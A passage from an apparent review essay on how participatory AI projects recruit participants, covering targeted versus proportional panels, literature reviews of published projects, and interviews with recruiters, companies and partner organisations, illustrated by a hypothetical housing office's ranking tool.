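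A proportional panel works less well when the harm falls on a few people. Suppose 1% of residents are deaf and use sign language, and the housing office plans to replace its counter staff with a voice assistant. A panel of 40 drawn in proportion to the population would have no deaf signer about two times in three. A single deaf member could describe the problem but could hardly speak for signers of different ages and backgrounds, and the 39 hearing members could outvote that person. To learn how its assistant will fail, the office needs to recruit many more deaf people than their share of the population.

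Targeted recruitment of this kind takes a lot of work. *Nothing about us without us* (2025) surveyed deaf and hard-of-hearing people about sign language technology. The researchers contacted more than 120 organisations and individuals in 35 countries, posted in 39 Facebook groups and translated the questions into ten spoken languages. They recruited 42 participants. Even if these had been a random sample, a result of 50% would have had a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A group this size can uncover problems that hearing designers had missed, but it cannot establish how common an opinion is among deaf people worldwide.

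Targeted recruitment can also wear out the people it relies on. In *Participant Recruitment in Accessibility Research*, May, Hassan and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers may overburden some disabled participants, and that the people they recruit may not reflect the diversity of the community. Self-selection therefore affects targeted recruitment too. An office that always asks the same deaf association will hear from its active members, much as Vines and colleagues heard from older people with two decades of experience in university studies.

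Surveys can combine the two approaches. For example, if applicants for subsidised flats make up 10% of a city, the office could survey 500 of them and 500 other residents. If 60% of the applicants and 30% of the others want overcrowding to come first, the raw total is 45%, but weighting each group by its real size gives 33%. The office gets a fair estimate for the whole city and a much more precise one for applicants than it would from a proportional survey of 1,000. A panel that meets in a room cannot do this, because its members cannot weight each argument by the size of the speaker's group.

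The office also cannot use statistics to decide whether to act on the 33% or the 60%. It has to judge whether the ranking is a matter for everyone who pays for the flats or mainly for those whose lives it will change. The case for targeting is strongest where a small group bears a serious harm that others would barely notice. But someone has to decide who counts as most affected, which gives the organisers more discretion than a random draw does. I expect most projects to need both a proportional panel for the overall aim and a targeted one to look for harms.

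### The dispute over "hard to reach"

Researchers often call the groups missing from their samples "hard to reach". In *Who Gets Heard?*, De, Kanthawala and Maddox (2025) call this a myth when it is applied to recruiting "non-WEIRD" populations. WEIRD societies are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and they supply most research participants.

In the formula, a group can be missing because its members refuse (a is low) or because nobody asked them (p is close to zero). The label "hard to reach" suggests refusal, but there is evidence that not being asked is common. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024) examined papers from a conference on social media research and found that 37% used data exclusively from Western countries. The figures were 76% at CHI and 84% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. About 14% of the world's people live in Western societies,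 according to an essay from the US National Communication Association. Refusals alone are unlikely to explain this gap, but these are counts of papers and do not show how many people in each country the researchers approached.

Some people also refuse invitations. The same essay says that many factors make some populations hard to reach, and that members of stigmatised communities are often reluctant to identify themselves. In *RelAItionship Building* (2025), developers of AI systems report similar trouble with certain impacted communities. But a low acceptance rate depends as much on the invitation as on the people who receive it. i2Insights (2026), drawing on British workshops about brain health, argues that phrases such as "hard to reach" draw attention away from where trust already exists and how research could start there. People who have had exhausting or harmful dealings with housing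 or immigration offices have good reason to be wary of another official letter.

*Beyond the Binary* offers a small hint that the recruitment route matters. Four of the nine people the researchers first approached through personal contacts and social media agreed to take part, compared with nine of the 57 eligible users on Prolific. These numbers are tiny, though, and people approached personally may differ from platform users in other ways. The survey of deaf people points the other way, since its researchers recruited widely through community groups and still found only 42 participants. To separate the effect of the route from the group's reluctance, researchers would have to split one list of people at random, send half an official letter, have a trusted organisation contact the rest, and compare the acceptance rates.

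## Reviews of published projects

Several research teams have studied recruitment by reading many published papers and sorting them by features such as who took part, who chose the participants and what the participants could decide. The counts show what is common in published work, but they depend on what project teams wrote about themselves and which projects the reviewers included.

### Recruitment routes

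*RelAItionship Building*, by a team at the University of Michigan, is the only one of these reviews devoted to recruitment. The team took a broad view of participation and covered 37 AI projects, including ImageNet, the Moral Machine and the algorithm for selecting citizens' assemblies. They grouped the recruitment routes into four kinds.

| Recruitment route | Projects | What it included |
|---|---|---|
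| Organisations | 22 | Advocacy groups, social services, employers, universities, online communities |
| Advertising and online channels | 17 | Social media, websites, posters, mailing lists, radio, loudspeaker announcements |
| Personal networks | 10 | Direct contacts, word of mouth, knocking on doors |
| Events | 6 | Conferences, training sessions, village meetings |

The numbers add up to more than 37 because many projects combined recruitment routes. All ten projects that used personal networks also used another route. Judging by their papers, ten others recruited only through organisations.

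The first category is very broad, because a union that can bargain for its members and an employer that forwards an email both count as organisations. The popularity of this route therefore does not mean that most participants had the kind of backing the repair workers in Örebro had.

Wacnik and colleagues reviewed 88 articles on participatory design in general that design journals and conferences had published by May 2022, and 62 discussed recruitment. Most of the 62 described the pool of people the designers drew on in more detail than how the designers reached them. In 17 articles, the designers decided what kind of person they needed and then looked for people who fit. For example, one team designing a memory aid found several people with amnesia through professional contacts. The pool was a company's employees in 14 articles, volunteers from an interested organisation in ten, the general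 public in nine, a class of students in eight, and expert users in four.

Managers sent some of the employees who took part, and teachers sent some of the students. Wacnik and colleagues do not count how often this happened, but 22 of the 62 articles drew participants from a workplace or a class, where people may find it awkward to refuse even if participation is officially voluntary.

Requiring people to attend has one statistical advantage, because reluctant people come too. If a hospital drew ten radiographers at random and required them all to help design a new X-ray system, there would be no self-selection. In practice, a manager is more likely to pick the ten and may leave out anyone who complains about new systems. The group then reflects the manager's preferences rather than volunteers' enthusiasm, and participants may not feel free to criticise a project their employer has already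 approved.

Wacnik and colleagues worry more about volunteers, because many projects ask for a lot of unpaid time and the people who can spare it may be unusual. They recommend advertising widely, offering incentives and keeping track of who replies. They also conclude that the most successful projects put a lot of work into recruitment. This is plausible, but they had no measure of success, and they point out that few of the articles evaluated whether participatory design had worked.

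### What the papers leave out

Only 17 of the 37 projects in the Michigan review described how they recruited every group that took part. In six projects, the reviewers could not tell who had initiated recruitment for at least one group. Some papers named their partner organisations. Others gave only the type, such as "a nonprofit", which may protect people's privacy but makes the recruitment hard to repeat.

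Other reviewers also found gaps in how projects were reported. Twenty-six of the 88 design articles did not discuss recruitment. Magana Arango and Shilton's *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks* collected 95 participatory AI projects from around the world, searching YouTube talks and reports as well as academic papers. It found detailed descriptions of methods for 57 of them.

Suppose the housing office publishes a paper stating that it "recruited twelve tenants through a local charity". The charity might have written to all 900 of its clients, or a caseworker might have phoned twelve people who usually say yes. Perhaps 40 others refused because they distrusted the office. That sentence gives only the number who accepted. To judge how self-selection affected the group, a reader also needs the number invited and some description of both the people invited and those who accepted.

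The gaps also make the counts of recruitment routes less reliable. A project may begin when a friend introduces the researcher to a charity's director, but the paper may mention only the charity. The five researchers the Michigan team interviewed all relied heavily on personal networks, so the count of ten projects out of 37 that recruited this way is probably too low.

Magana Arango and Shilton searched only in English and Spanish, and 52% of the projects in their review came from North America and Europe, compared with eight projects from Asia and seven from Africa. They kept adding projects until new ones no longer brought a new region, theory or method. This method finds variety but gives poor estimates of how common each kind of project is, which they were not trying to measure.

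### Users, data creators and stand-ins

The Michigan team also found that decision users, the people who operate a system or act on its output, took part in 24 of the 37 projects. Data creators, who supply or label data, took part in 23, and decision subjects in only 14. In the housing example, a project would be more likely to involve the caseworkers who use the ranking, or people paid to label old files, than the applicants the tool ranks.

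A project can have reasonable grounds for recruiting only users. One hospital team left out patients because its tool was meant for staff, and patients had a less direct connection to it. Users are also easier to find, since they often share an employer. But a nurse and a patient may disagree about which mistakes matter most, and a project that recruits only nurses will not hear the patient's view from the patient.

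Some projects use stand-ins for the people affected. Delgado and colleagues found several kinds in their review of 80 papers on participatory AI. In a Finnish project on rescue services, workshop participants imagined the viewpoints of customers and rescue workers. Another team, designing a counselling chatbot, hired actors trained to play patients. In other projects, user-experience specialists spoke with the affected people and told the engineers what they had learned.

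Seven of the articles that Wacnik and colleagues reviewed used invented characters or scenarios. In one, policy obstacles kept children out of the design studio, so the designers of a website for children asked themselves what the invented characters "Rachel" and "Dodge" would think. Wacnik and colleagues count this as indirect participation.

A stand-in with relevant experience can be useful. A caseworker who has met 500 applicants, for example, may notice patterns that no single applicant could see. But an actor or an invented child cannot mention a problem that nobody on the team has thought of, refuse to take part, or object to what the designers do with their answers.

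Software is a newer kind of stand-in for participants. Participants make a series of choices, a model learns to predict them, and the model then votes on the participants' behalf in thousands of later cases. This saves participants from having to vote a hundred times a day, but the model keeps voting according to the preferences they had when it was trained. An applicant who gave priority to waiting time in March may care more about damp after a winter in a mouldy flat, and the model's votes will not reflect this change unless someone asks the applicant again.

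### How much control participants get

Delgado and colleagues judged each of the 80 papers they reviewed on several aspects of participation, instead of giving it a single level on a scale from "consult" to "own". Most of the projects were at the "consult" end.

In all 80 projects, participants helped to shape the user interface, such as how a system explains its output. In eight, they helped to decide the system's scope and purpose. A separate count found eight in which they had some say over the model itself, such as its objective. Yet 52 of the projects had the stated aim of making AI fit people's preferences and values better. A clearer explanation on the screen will not change who gets a flat, so a housing applicant who objects to the priority given to paying rent on time needs a say over the model's objective.

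Contact with participants was also usually brief. Sixty-eight projects asked people about their preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of these asked only once. Only 18 of the 80 papers described working with the same participants more than once, and three involved community members from beginning to end.

None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. This finding partly reflects the selection of papers, since Delgado and colleagues included a paper only if it described the design of an AI system. If residents had persuaded a city to use a paper form instead, the project would probably not have produced such a paper. The finding shows that published AI projects tend to start with the decision to use AI already made, but it doesn't measure how often communities turn AI down.

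The search also favoured academic projects. Delgado and colleagues searched computing conferences for papers that used terms such as "participatory" or "co-design". They acknowledge that they may have missed journal articles, policy institute reports and projects described in other terms. For example, if a tenants' association forced changes to a scoring tool, the search would miss it unless somebody wrote a conference paper about it.

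Wacnik and colleagues report much more sustained involvement in design generally. Participants contributed at several stages in 65 of their 88 articles, and 79 articles described more than one activity. Participation may well be shallower in AI than in other kinds of design, but the two teams also counted different things. If a design team interviewed ten nurses and later tested a prototype with ten others, the project had two activities, although no nurse took part twice.

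### Why a newer review looks more hopeful

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) describes an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects. The largest categories are community-led projects (39), co-design (26) and participatory governance (22), and only six projects are public consultations. People helped define the problem in 85 projects (65%), whereas Delgado and colleagues found that participants shaped the scope and purpose in 10% of the projects they reviewed.

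Participation may have improved, since 96 of the projects in the atlas began in 2021 or later. But the rule for including a project could explain much of the difference. Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed a way for affected people, community representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions about the system. User testing without such influence did not qualify. Besides research papers, the atlas also draws on project websites and public registers, where charities and city governments describe their work.

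This effect can be strong. Suppose that, of 100 projects, ten let participants define the problem and 90 only ask for their opinions about the screen. A reviewer who includes all 100 will report that 10% let participants define the problem. A second reviewer starts from the same 100 projects but includes only those with documented influence. If that leaves the ten and ten others that have a formal complaints procedure, this reviewer will report 50%.

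A documented way to influence decisions may also go unused, as when a city publishes a feedback form for its algorithms and ignores every message. Mushkani graded the evidence for each project, giving 98 the top grade and 25 the lowest, and marked 24 as candidates for further review. These 24 were often about governance or consultation. Mushkani describes the atlas as a map of what public documents make visible and warns against treating it as a census.

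The reviews do agree that participants seldom help to make the technical choices about the model. In the atlas, people took part in training the model in 16 projects and in developing it in nine, the two lowest figures for any stage. Delgado and colleagues found participants influencing the model in eight of 80 papers. In the Michigan corpus, people joined specifically at model design and training in five projects, fewer than at any other single point, although another 11 projects involved people at every point. This agreement is fairly convincing because the reviewers used such different rules for including projects.

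The reviews overlap, so together they are less convincing than independent reviews would be. Mushkani started from the 95 projects that Magana Arango and Shilton had collected, and the Michigan team took some of its cases from Delgado and colleagues. Later papers also repeat earlier findings. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) write in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* that projects mostly ask people for input on separate details, without letting them make the main design decisions. They cite Delgado and colleagues for this, so it should not count as separate evidence.

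### Does the way a project recruits go with the control it shares?

Project leaders identified and chose the participants in 74 of the 80 papers that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. In the other six, the teams built relationships with community groups and used them to help decide who would take part. These figures are not enough to link how participants were chosen to how little control they had, because six projects are very few to compare with 74, and the overall totals do not show whether the six were among those that let participants shape the project's purpose.

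One table in the appendix of *RelAItionship Building* lists the projects in which researchers initiated recruitment and those in which participants did, for example because a community approached the researchers. Another lists the level of participation each project reached. The paper does not combine the tables. The following counts, which are not in the paper, come from matching project names across them and allow a rough comparison of participation levels by who initiated recruitment.

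| Projects in which | Number | Coded "own" |
|---|---|---|
| participants initiated recruitment | 5 | 3 |
| researchers initiated recruitment | 24 | 5 |
| the line between the two was unclear | 4 | 2 |
| decision subjects took part | 14 | 4 |
| decision subjects did not take part | 23 | 6 |
| the papers mention one kind of recruitment route | 16 | 2 |
| the papers mention two or more kinds | 17 | 7 |

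Participants "owned" some part of the work in three of the five projects where they initiated recruitment (60%), and in five of the 24 where researchers did (21%). This difference is consistent with Maas and Moreno Inglés's argument that the power to invite is part of design control. But if the coders had judged ownership differently in one of the five projects, the 60% would have been 40% or 80%.

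Two projects also count in both rows because researchers recruited some of the people and others came forward themselves. If these projects are excluded, two of the three participant-initiated projects and four of the other 22 have an "own" code. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. If the six codes were assigned at random among the 25 projects, at least two of the three participant-initiated ones would receive one about 13% of the time.

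A single project could also have several levels. One project on workers and algorithmic management has the codes "include", "collaborate" and "own", presumably because different people had different roles. The tables do not show whether the people who initiated recruitment ended up with control.

Participants in projects coded "own" may also have had less control than the code suggests. At least two of the ten projects are audits, in which people investigate a system that somebody else runs. In one, everyday users worked together to find harms caused by algorithms. They may have fully controlled the investigation but had no control over the algorithms.

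Even a large and reliable difference would not show what caused it. A community that approaches researchers probably already has an organisation, a clear problem and some confidence, which could explain both why it approached them and why it kept control. The coding may also exaggerate the difference, since a reader who learns that a community started the work has a reason to mark it "own". The Michigan team chose its 37 projects to cover many kinds of participation, so the percentages would not describe AI projects in general even if the sample were ten times as large.

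Participants reached "own" about as often in projects that included decision subjects (29%) as in those that did not (26%). This fits the argument that including the people a system affects does not by itself give them power, though the numbers are again too small to exclude a moderate effect.

Seven of the 17 projects that used several kinds of recruitment route reached "own", compared with two of the 16 that used one. A team that works closely with a community may find people in several ways. But a project with many groups of participants also needs more routes, and has more chances for one of those groups to be coded "own". With several comparisons in such a small collection, one or two striking differences are also likely to occur by chance.

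### Who counts as an expert

The Michigan researchers write that recruitment can affect how control is shared, as well as models' values and performance. They cite a conceptual argument by Vines and colleagues for the effect on control. For the effect on models, they cite *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024), a review of how machine learning papers describe the experts they involve. The review shows one way recruitment could affect models, but it cannot show that this happens, because Díaz and Smith did not train or test any models.

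Díaz and Smith searched a large computer science bibliography for titles containing phrases such as "domain expert" and "non-expert", and kept 112 papers about building machine learning systems. Of these, 51 gave no explicit criterion for who was an expert or a non-expert. Sometimes the details of the study gave a clue. In one paper, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. For 29 papers, Díaz and Smith could not work out any definition.

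When Díaz and Smith could find or infer a paper's basis for calling people experts, it was usually profession (31 papers), education or certification (30), or work experience (20). Some papers used more than one. For example, one team wanted board-certified dermatologists, and another wanted engineers with over ten years of experience maintaining machines. Díaz and Smith's list has no category for people who know a problem from living with it.

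A definition of this kind works as a recruitment rule because it determines who can be invited. Suppose the housing office wants experts to mark old files as urgent or not urgent, and defines an expert as someone with a degree in social work or ten years as a caseworker. Perhaps 400 people in the city qualify, and eight of them (2%) have lived in an overcrowded flat. Even if the office invited all 400, paid them well and got every one to accept, 98% of the panel would never have lived in an overcrowded flat.

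For the file in the earlier example, which annotators with that experience would mark urgent 80% of the time and others 30%, this panel's expected share of "urgent" labels is

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.31

so a majority vote of the panel would almost certainly give "not urgent". If the office had instead defined an expert as someone who has lived in an overcrowded flat, the expected share would be 80% and the label would be "urgent". The office could recruit with perfect fairness under either definition and still teach the model opposite things.

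This matters most when a label is a judgement about what is important, and less when the task has a more definite answer. In one of the papers, experts read waveforms to detect whether a mechanical ventilator was out of step with a patient's breathing. Professional training is a sensible criterion for choosing these experts, because having been on a ventilator would not teach anyone to read the waveforms. Readers still need to know what the training was, and they can't learn that from the word "experts" alone.

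Díaz and Smith describe a case where different kinds of expertise led to different labels. Patton and colleagues asked social work students and members of a community to label tweets that might predict offline violence. The community members recognised details about gang interactions that the students missed, even though the students had formal training and community members had prepared them for the task. Díaz and Smith say it is unclear how these differences may have affected the model's performance. Some extra details might have improved its predictions, and others might have been too rare for it to learn from.

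The review's search is also biased, because it finds only papers with "expert" in the title. It would miss a project that recruited tenants and called them "community members." The results therefore show whom researchers call experts, and may understate how often researchers learn from other people.

Experts did not usually have much control over the design. Díaz and Smith used nine codes for what experts did, and these five show the range.

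| Role | Times coded for experts | What the expert did |
|---|---|---|
| Source data provider | 37 | Supplied labels or examples for training or testing |
| Informant | 32 | Explained facts or checked that something was right |
| End user | 29 | Used the system or tried it out |
| Consultant | 18 | Gave advice about the problem without designing the model |
| Designer | 4 | Helped decide what the system should do or how it should work |

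Experts provided source data about nine times as often as they served as designers. They helped with data collection in 44 cases and with formulating the problem in four, and only 18 of the 112 papers involved them in more than one phase.

Most of these experts worked in professions with relatively good pay and social status, so low status cannot be the main reason so few became designers. Díaz and Smith suggest that developers tend to treat expertise as something to extract from a person, as they would from a textbook. A developer who thinks this way has little reason to include an expert in discussions of a system's aims. Recruiting a more senior dermatologist, or a tenant instead of a caseworker, would not change that.

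## Interviews with people who recruit and with community partners

Several researchers have asked recruiters why they chose certain people and whom they failed to reach, details that published papers often leave out. A few have also asked the organisations that help recruiters find people.

### How recruiters choose

In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 participation brokers, who decide who takes part in a machine learning project and turn participants' contributions into inputs for the system. Ten worked in universities, five in civil society, two in industry and one in government. Half of their projects were in the United States.

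Most of the brokers had started their projects themselves, and in every setting they relied heavily on organisations and communities they already knew. One said it was crucial to have a trusted partner who could bring people together. Some also preferred existing groups because they thought working with them would make power less uneven. That fits the experience of the repair workers in Örebro, but the broker still chooses which group to approach.

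The brokers usually prioritized a system's intended users, such as the medical staff who would work with a diagnostic tool, and often found it harder to involve decision subjects, such as the patients. One said the field was "nowhere near" having patients take part in developing algorithms. The same broker said that innovation is not a process of building consensus, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty was in reaching patients and how much was reluctance to include them. Another broker questioned whether someone who only consumes a product needs to be included.

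Some brokers attributed the problem to indifference. But brokers in civil society mostly worked with people after a system was already running, and some found that people were very frustrated with it. Timing may explain part of this difference. A housing applicant has little reason to spend an evening discussing a ranking tool until it has put their family near the bottom of the list, and by then the office has already paid for it.

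Recruiting the right people did not guarantee that their knowledge reached the model. Participants who labelled data knew a lot about the context, but a classification model needs each example in a fixed format. Brokers said people became frustrated when the conversation moved from their own problems to data formats. An applicant might explain that a flat is dry in summer but sets off a child's asthma every winter. If the only labels are "urgent" and "not urgent", the model gets one of those labels and not the explanation. The office could add a category for seasonal damp, but only if someone with the authority to change the categories heard about the problem.

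Several brokers ran tutorials so that participants could supply more usable data. In one project, participants learned why the developers needed data showing objects in different places and lighting. This training helps people contribute, but it mostly teaches them what data the model needs. Brokers found model development the hardest stage to open to participants, and several preferred to involve people in evaluation. In some projects in Africa, Asia and Latin America, participants could test a model and decide whether it was good enough to use, which is a form of control over the design.

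### Money, time and distrust

The five researchers interviewed for *RelAItionship Building* mostly wanted to recruit organisations as partners and reach individuals through them. The researchers found community projects harder to fund than work on defence and security. A team also has to pay the partner's staff for their time, and there is little money for maintaining a system after the research ends.

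Time was another obstacle, because a senior researcher has to find a problem of the right size for a student, and the team must then hold extra meetings and test prototypes in the field. Some interviewees also needed a new technical result for their careers. One interviewee suggested that researchers who want to do good without the work of involving communities might achieve more by writing open-source software.

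One researcher left out a group of stakeholders because the logistics, including approval from the university's ethics board, could have added years to the study. Ethics review, which is meant to protect participants, thus contributed to excluding some of them. The researcher regretted the decision and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. Such a sample may be enough to discover problems, though not to report what the group as a whole thinks.

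Distrust of universities made recruitment harder too. One interviewee said that researchers always work in the wake of whatever their university has done to a community. People may therefore turn down a recruiter because of something a colleague did years earlier. According to *RelAItionship Building*, Sum and colleagues' *You're in a Ferrari. I'm Waiting for the Bus* (2025) examines how exploitative relationships between a university and its neighbours affect later partnerships, and urges universities to reinvest in communities and researchers to stay in touch with them.

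Cold calls, in which a researcher contacts an organisation without an introduction, had mixed results. A colleague of one interviewee emailed dozens of local nonprofits and got no collaborations. Another interviewee said that an offer of payment from an unknown organisation can look like odd marketing research. Calls went better when the organisation had already heard of the researcher. The interviewees advised mentioning earlier projects, the pay and what the group could contribute.

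One interviewee deliberately kept making cold calls instead of relying only on personal networks, saying that staying "too close to home" means talking to the same people with the same interests. Recruiting through personal networks, the easiest route, therefore favours organisations that already know a researcher. It also favours senior researchers, who have had longer to build contacts.

Three of the five said that algorithms they had built for nonprofit partners went unused after the handover, either because researchers had moved to other universities or because a change in how the nonprofit collected data had made the algorithm obsolete. One collaboration collapsed just before deployment, although the nonprofit's chief executive had been very enthusiastic at the start. The researcher thought the nonprofit's people should have attended many more meetings, including the technical ones.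 Even when an algorithm went unused, some partners gained funding, better data collection or more credibility with governments.

### Recruitment inside companies

Companies often have more money than university teams, but they still struggle to recruit inclusive samples. Kallina and Singh (2024) interviewed practitioners in companies and other organisations for *Stakeholder Involvement for Responsible AI Development*. According to *RelAItionship Building*, 70% of them said their samples were not inclusive. They also found some groups difficult to identify and contact, and thought these groups had little incentive to take part. The figure reflects the practitioners' own judgement, and they may have meant different things by "inclusive".

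In a later survey, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) asked 130 practitioners about one AI system each had worked on, including whom they expected it to affect and whom the project had involved. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages.

| Group | Practitioners who expected the system to affect the group | How many of them involved it | Practitioners who did not expect this | How many of them involved it |
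|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical end users | 97 | 60 (62%) | 33 | 15 (45%) |
| Affected people who do not use the system | 42 | 6 (14%) | 88 | 8 (9%) |
| General public | 37 | 3 (8%) | 93 | 2 (2%) |

Practitioners involved each group somewhat more often when they expected their system to affect it, but the differences were not statistically significant. Kallina and colleagues conclude that an expected impact on a group did not make its involvement more likely. That conclusion is too strong, because with only five cases of public involvement in total, the survey could easily have missed a large difference. It is much clearer that involvement was low. Of the 42 practitioners who expected their system to affect non-users, 36 reported involving none of them.

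The true level may be even lower, because the survey's invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement and so probably attracted people who were interested in it. Most respondents lived in Europe, and 99 of the 130 came from Prolific, the paid research platform, so the figures may not describe companies elsewhere.

When asked who decides whom to involve, 44% of respondents named the development team, 35% senior executives and 35% the legal team. Only 9% named user-experience researchers, who study the people who use a product. The most common reason for involving anyone was to understand stakeholders' needs (58%), while 11% wanted to give agency to the people the system would affect. Projects mostly brought in outsiders to test prototypes or usability, after the main aim was settled. None of the ten practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed had set a system's objective with its users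 or other affected people.

One of the ten described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". *Going public* includes a similar account from an employee of a large technology company, which said to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. These are two anecdotes, but they show how recruitment could be misused. The easiest way to get a different answer is to ask different people, and a published account that described only the last group would look normal.

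The nine company practitioners in *Going public* also said participation was expensive and that often nobody was clearly responsible for it. Two interviewees said companies often assembled subject experts instead of laypeople. General-purpose systems made it harder to plan who should take part. A housing office can list the applicants its tool will rank, but a chatbot may affect almost anyone, including people who never use it. One company brought members of the public together to discuss AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company did not find it useful. These interviews ended in January 2023, so the companies may work differently now.

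Legal duties might change whom companies invite. In Kallina and colleagues' survey, 17% of practitioners in regulated industries had involved affected non-users, compared with 5% in other industries. The gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They suggest requiring companies to report at the outset how they agreed on a system's objective with affected communities.

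### What partner organisations say

For *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from nonprofits, international organisations and government services about 14 "AI for social good" projects, on subjects such as farming, refugees and public health. The projects' technical partners were universities, companies, volunteers and short-term programmes.

Funders often decided what a project would be about. One organisation sent several ideas to a technology company that was offering a grant. The company picked one that was not the organisation's priority and provided three months of help from a student team. The students published a paper about their model, but the organisation never used the model. Another interviewee described building a data platform with everything the funder wanted to see, and warned that such a product may fail because nobody else wants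 it in that form.

The organisations did much of the recruitment. A project in India offered health information to mothers by phone, and its staff had assumed that people would sign up. Many were afraid to give out their numbers because of earlier scams involving health programmes, so the staff had to talk to them and win their trust. The interviewee from a project on an Indigenous language said the organisation had close links to the community that the university lacked. Yet when the two applied for a grant together, the interviewee wondered whether to name the university as leader, because universities usually won the money.

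Only two of the 14 projects had been deployed by the time of the interviews, though some were still running. One was a chatbot for farmers, and the other was a platform for detecting misinformation that used a simple linear regression instead of a more advanced model. Many interviewees lowered their expectations as the work went on and came to value the publicity or what they had learned.

The title comes from an interviewee who wished that researchers would ask what an organisation needs before choosing a tool. Lin and colleagues point out that in both deployed projects the organisation had been involved from the start, had helped to lead the work and had received training. The interviewees had started seven of the 14 projects on their organisations' behalf, including both that were deployed. But if who started a project made no difference, both deployed projects would still fall among those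 seven about 23% of the time. The other five were not deployed, so having an interviewee start a project was not enough to get it deployed.

*Towards Equitable Community-Industry Collaborations* (Erete, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) looked at the experiences of community nonprofits that had partnered with technology companies. *AMINA* (2026), a paper on AI for nonprofits that help immigrants, cites it as a call for partnerships that confront unequal power. A nonprofit that needs a company's money or software may find it hard to object to the company's plans, even when the nonprofit's staff know the community far better.

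### Who speaks for the community

A partner organisation can solve several of a recruiter's problems because people trust it and it knows whom to call, but it also decides who hears about the project. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in overcrowded flats are clients of a housing charity. If the housing office writes to all 1,000 and 2% accept, it gets 20 participants. If the charity contacts those 300 clients instead and 20% accept, the office gets 60.

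But the charity mainly helps families who have been on the waiting list for years, and 60% of its clients want waiting time to count most, compared with 20% of the other 700 people. The true figure for everyone in overcrowded flats is 32% (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%). The estimate from the charity's group would be 60%, and the group would also look like the better sample because it has 60 participants instead of 20. Recruiting through a trusted partner can therefore raise the acceptance rate while making the result less accurate.

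The problem gets worse if the charity picks participants itself. Its staff may choose people who speak well in meetings, or who will not embarrass the charity when it hopes for another grant. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that staff may have incentives to put the values of managers and AI developers ahead of those of community members. They also note that one employee's views may differ from the organisation's. In one project, the interviewee wanted an experiment, but colleagues expected a finished product.

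Partners can still be a good choice. Without the charity, the office might have had too few participants to learn anything, and an organised group can object to a plan more effectively than 20 strangers. One of the Michigan interviewees found that organisations with a grassroots membership were better able to bring in community members directly. The office could ask the charity to invite every client instead of choosing a few, work with a second organisation that has different members, and keep writing to people who belong to neither. It could then report the clients' answers separately from everyone else's.

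Recruitment also burdens partners. *Enhancing Reentry Support Programs Through Digital Literacy Integration* (2024) notes that nonprofits have typically given researchers access to hard-to-reach groups, and that scholars criticise the work and emotional strain this can place on the nonprofits. If the office asks the same charity to find people for every consultation, the charity's caseworkers will have less time for clients. A small organisation may have to refuse for that reason alone, leaving larger, better-funded ones to speak for everybody.

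### What a refusal can reveal

Most recruiters treat a refusal as a failure and leave it out of the published paper. *RelAItionship Building* recommends recording refusals and unanswered invitations, because they can show which communities are missing and why. For example, if the housing office invites 20 organisations, nine might accept, four decline and seven never reply. If three of those four work with migrants, the office learns that its panel may be missing migrants and that sending more letters probably won't help.

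A group may decline because it lacks staff, distrusts the office or objects to the tool itself, and each reason calls for a different response. Money could help in the first case and a different messenger in the second. In the third, the group has already given its opinion on the most important decision, and the office should count that as a finding instead of looking for a more agreeable group. Silence is harder to interpret. One Michigan interviewee thought that some of it reflected mistrust, but busy people also ignore emails. Recruiters can ask why someone declined, but they should not press for a reason, since people have no obligation to give one.

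Partners sometimes refuse requests on other people's behalf. An interviewee at an international organisation that works with refugees told Lin and colleagues about companies that wanted to try out their products on refugees. The interviewee found this unethical and wanted companies to wait until the organisation contacted them. This may well have protected refugees from a careless experiment, but it also meant that any who wanted to take part, or to tell the company directly that its product was a bad idea, never got the chance.

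The interview studies have missing people of their own.

| Study | People interviewed | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper and Zafiroglu | 18 brokers | Authors of papers at a 2020 workshop, then recommendations; 34 people contacted |
| *RelAItionship Building* | 5 researchers | Ten people already known to the team |
| *Going public* | 9 company practitioners and 3 outside experts | Industry contacts, people with a known interest, then recommendations |
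| Kallina and colleagues | 10 practitioners | Volunteers from their survey |
| Lin and colleagues | 16 staff of partner organisations | Emails to 50 organisations, 14 of which replied, then recommendations |

Like the recruiters they studied, these researchers relied on networks and volunteers. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that many people in industry and government were unavailable because of workload or worries about anonymity. Lin and colleagues probably found projects with more publicity and resources than usual, so failure may be even more common among other projects. These samples are too small and selective for a count such as "three out of five" to be a useful estimate of how often something happens, though it is evidence that it does happen.

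Interviewing more of the same kind of people would only partly help. Partnership on AI's *Making AI Inclusive* (2022) draws on nearly 70 interviews, more than a third of them with people based outside the United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada. But the interviewees were again mainly researchers and practitioners. Recruiters can say whom they called and what they hoped for, but they are less reliable judges of whether participants felt free to disagree, and they cannot know who would have accepted a different invitation.

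Staff at partner organisations can correct some of the recruiters' account, but they are not the farmers, mothers or refugees the projects were meant to help. None of the five studies in the table interviewed those people about taking part. Researchers can also check what recruiters say by watching a project as it unfolds. *Reimagining Participatory Agile Development in Community-Industry Partnerships* (Liang, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) followed, over several years, an effort to build software with community health workers that began in 2020. Researchers who are present can see who speaks in a meeting and who stops coming, which a recruiter may not notice or may prefer not to mention.

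## Case reports of shared and withheld control

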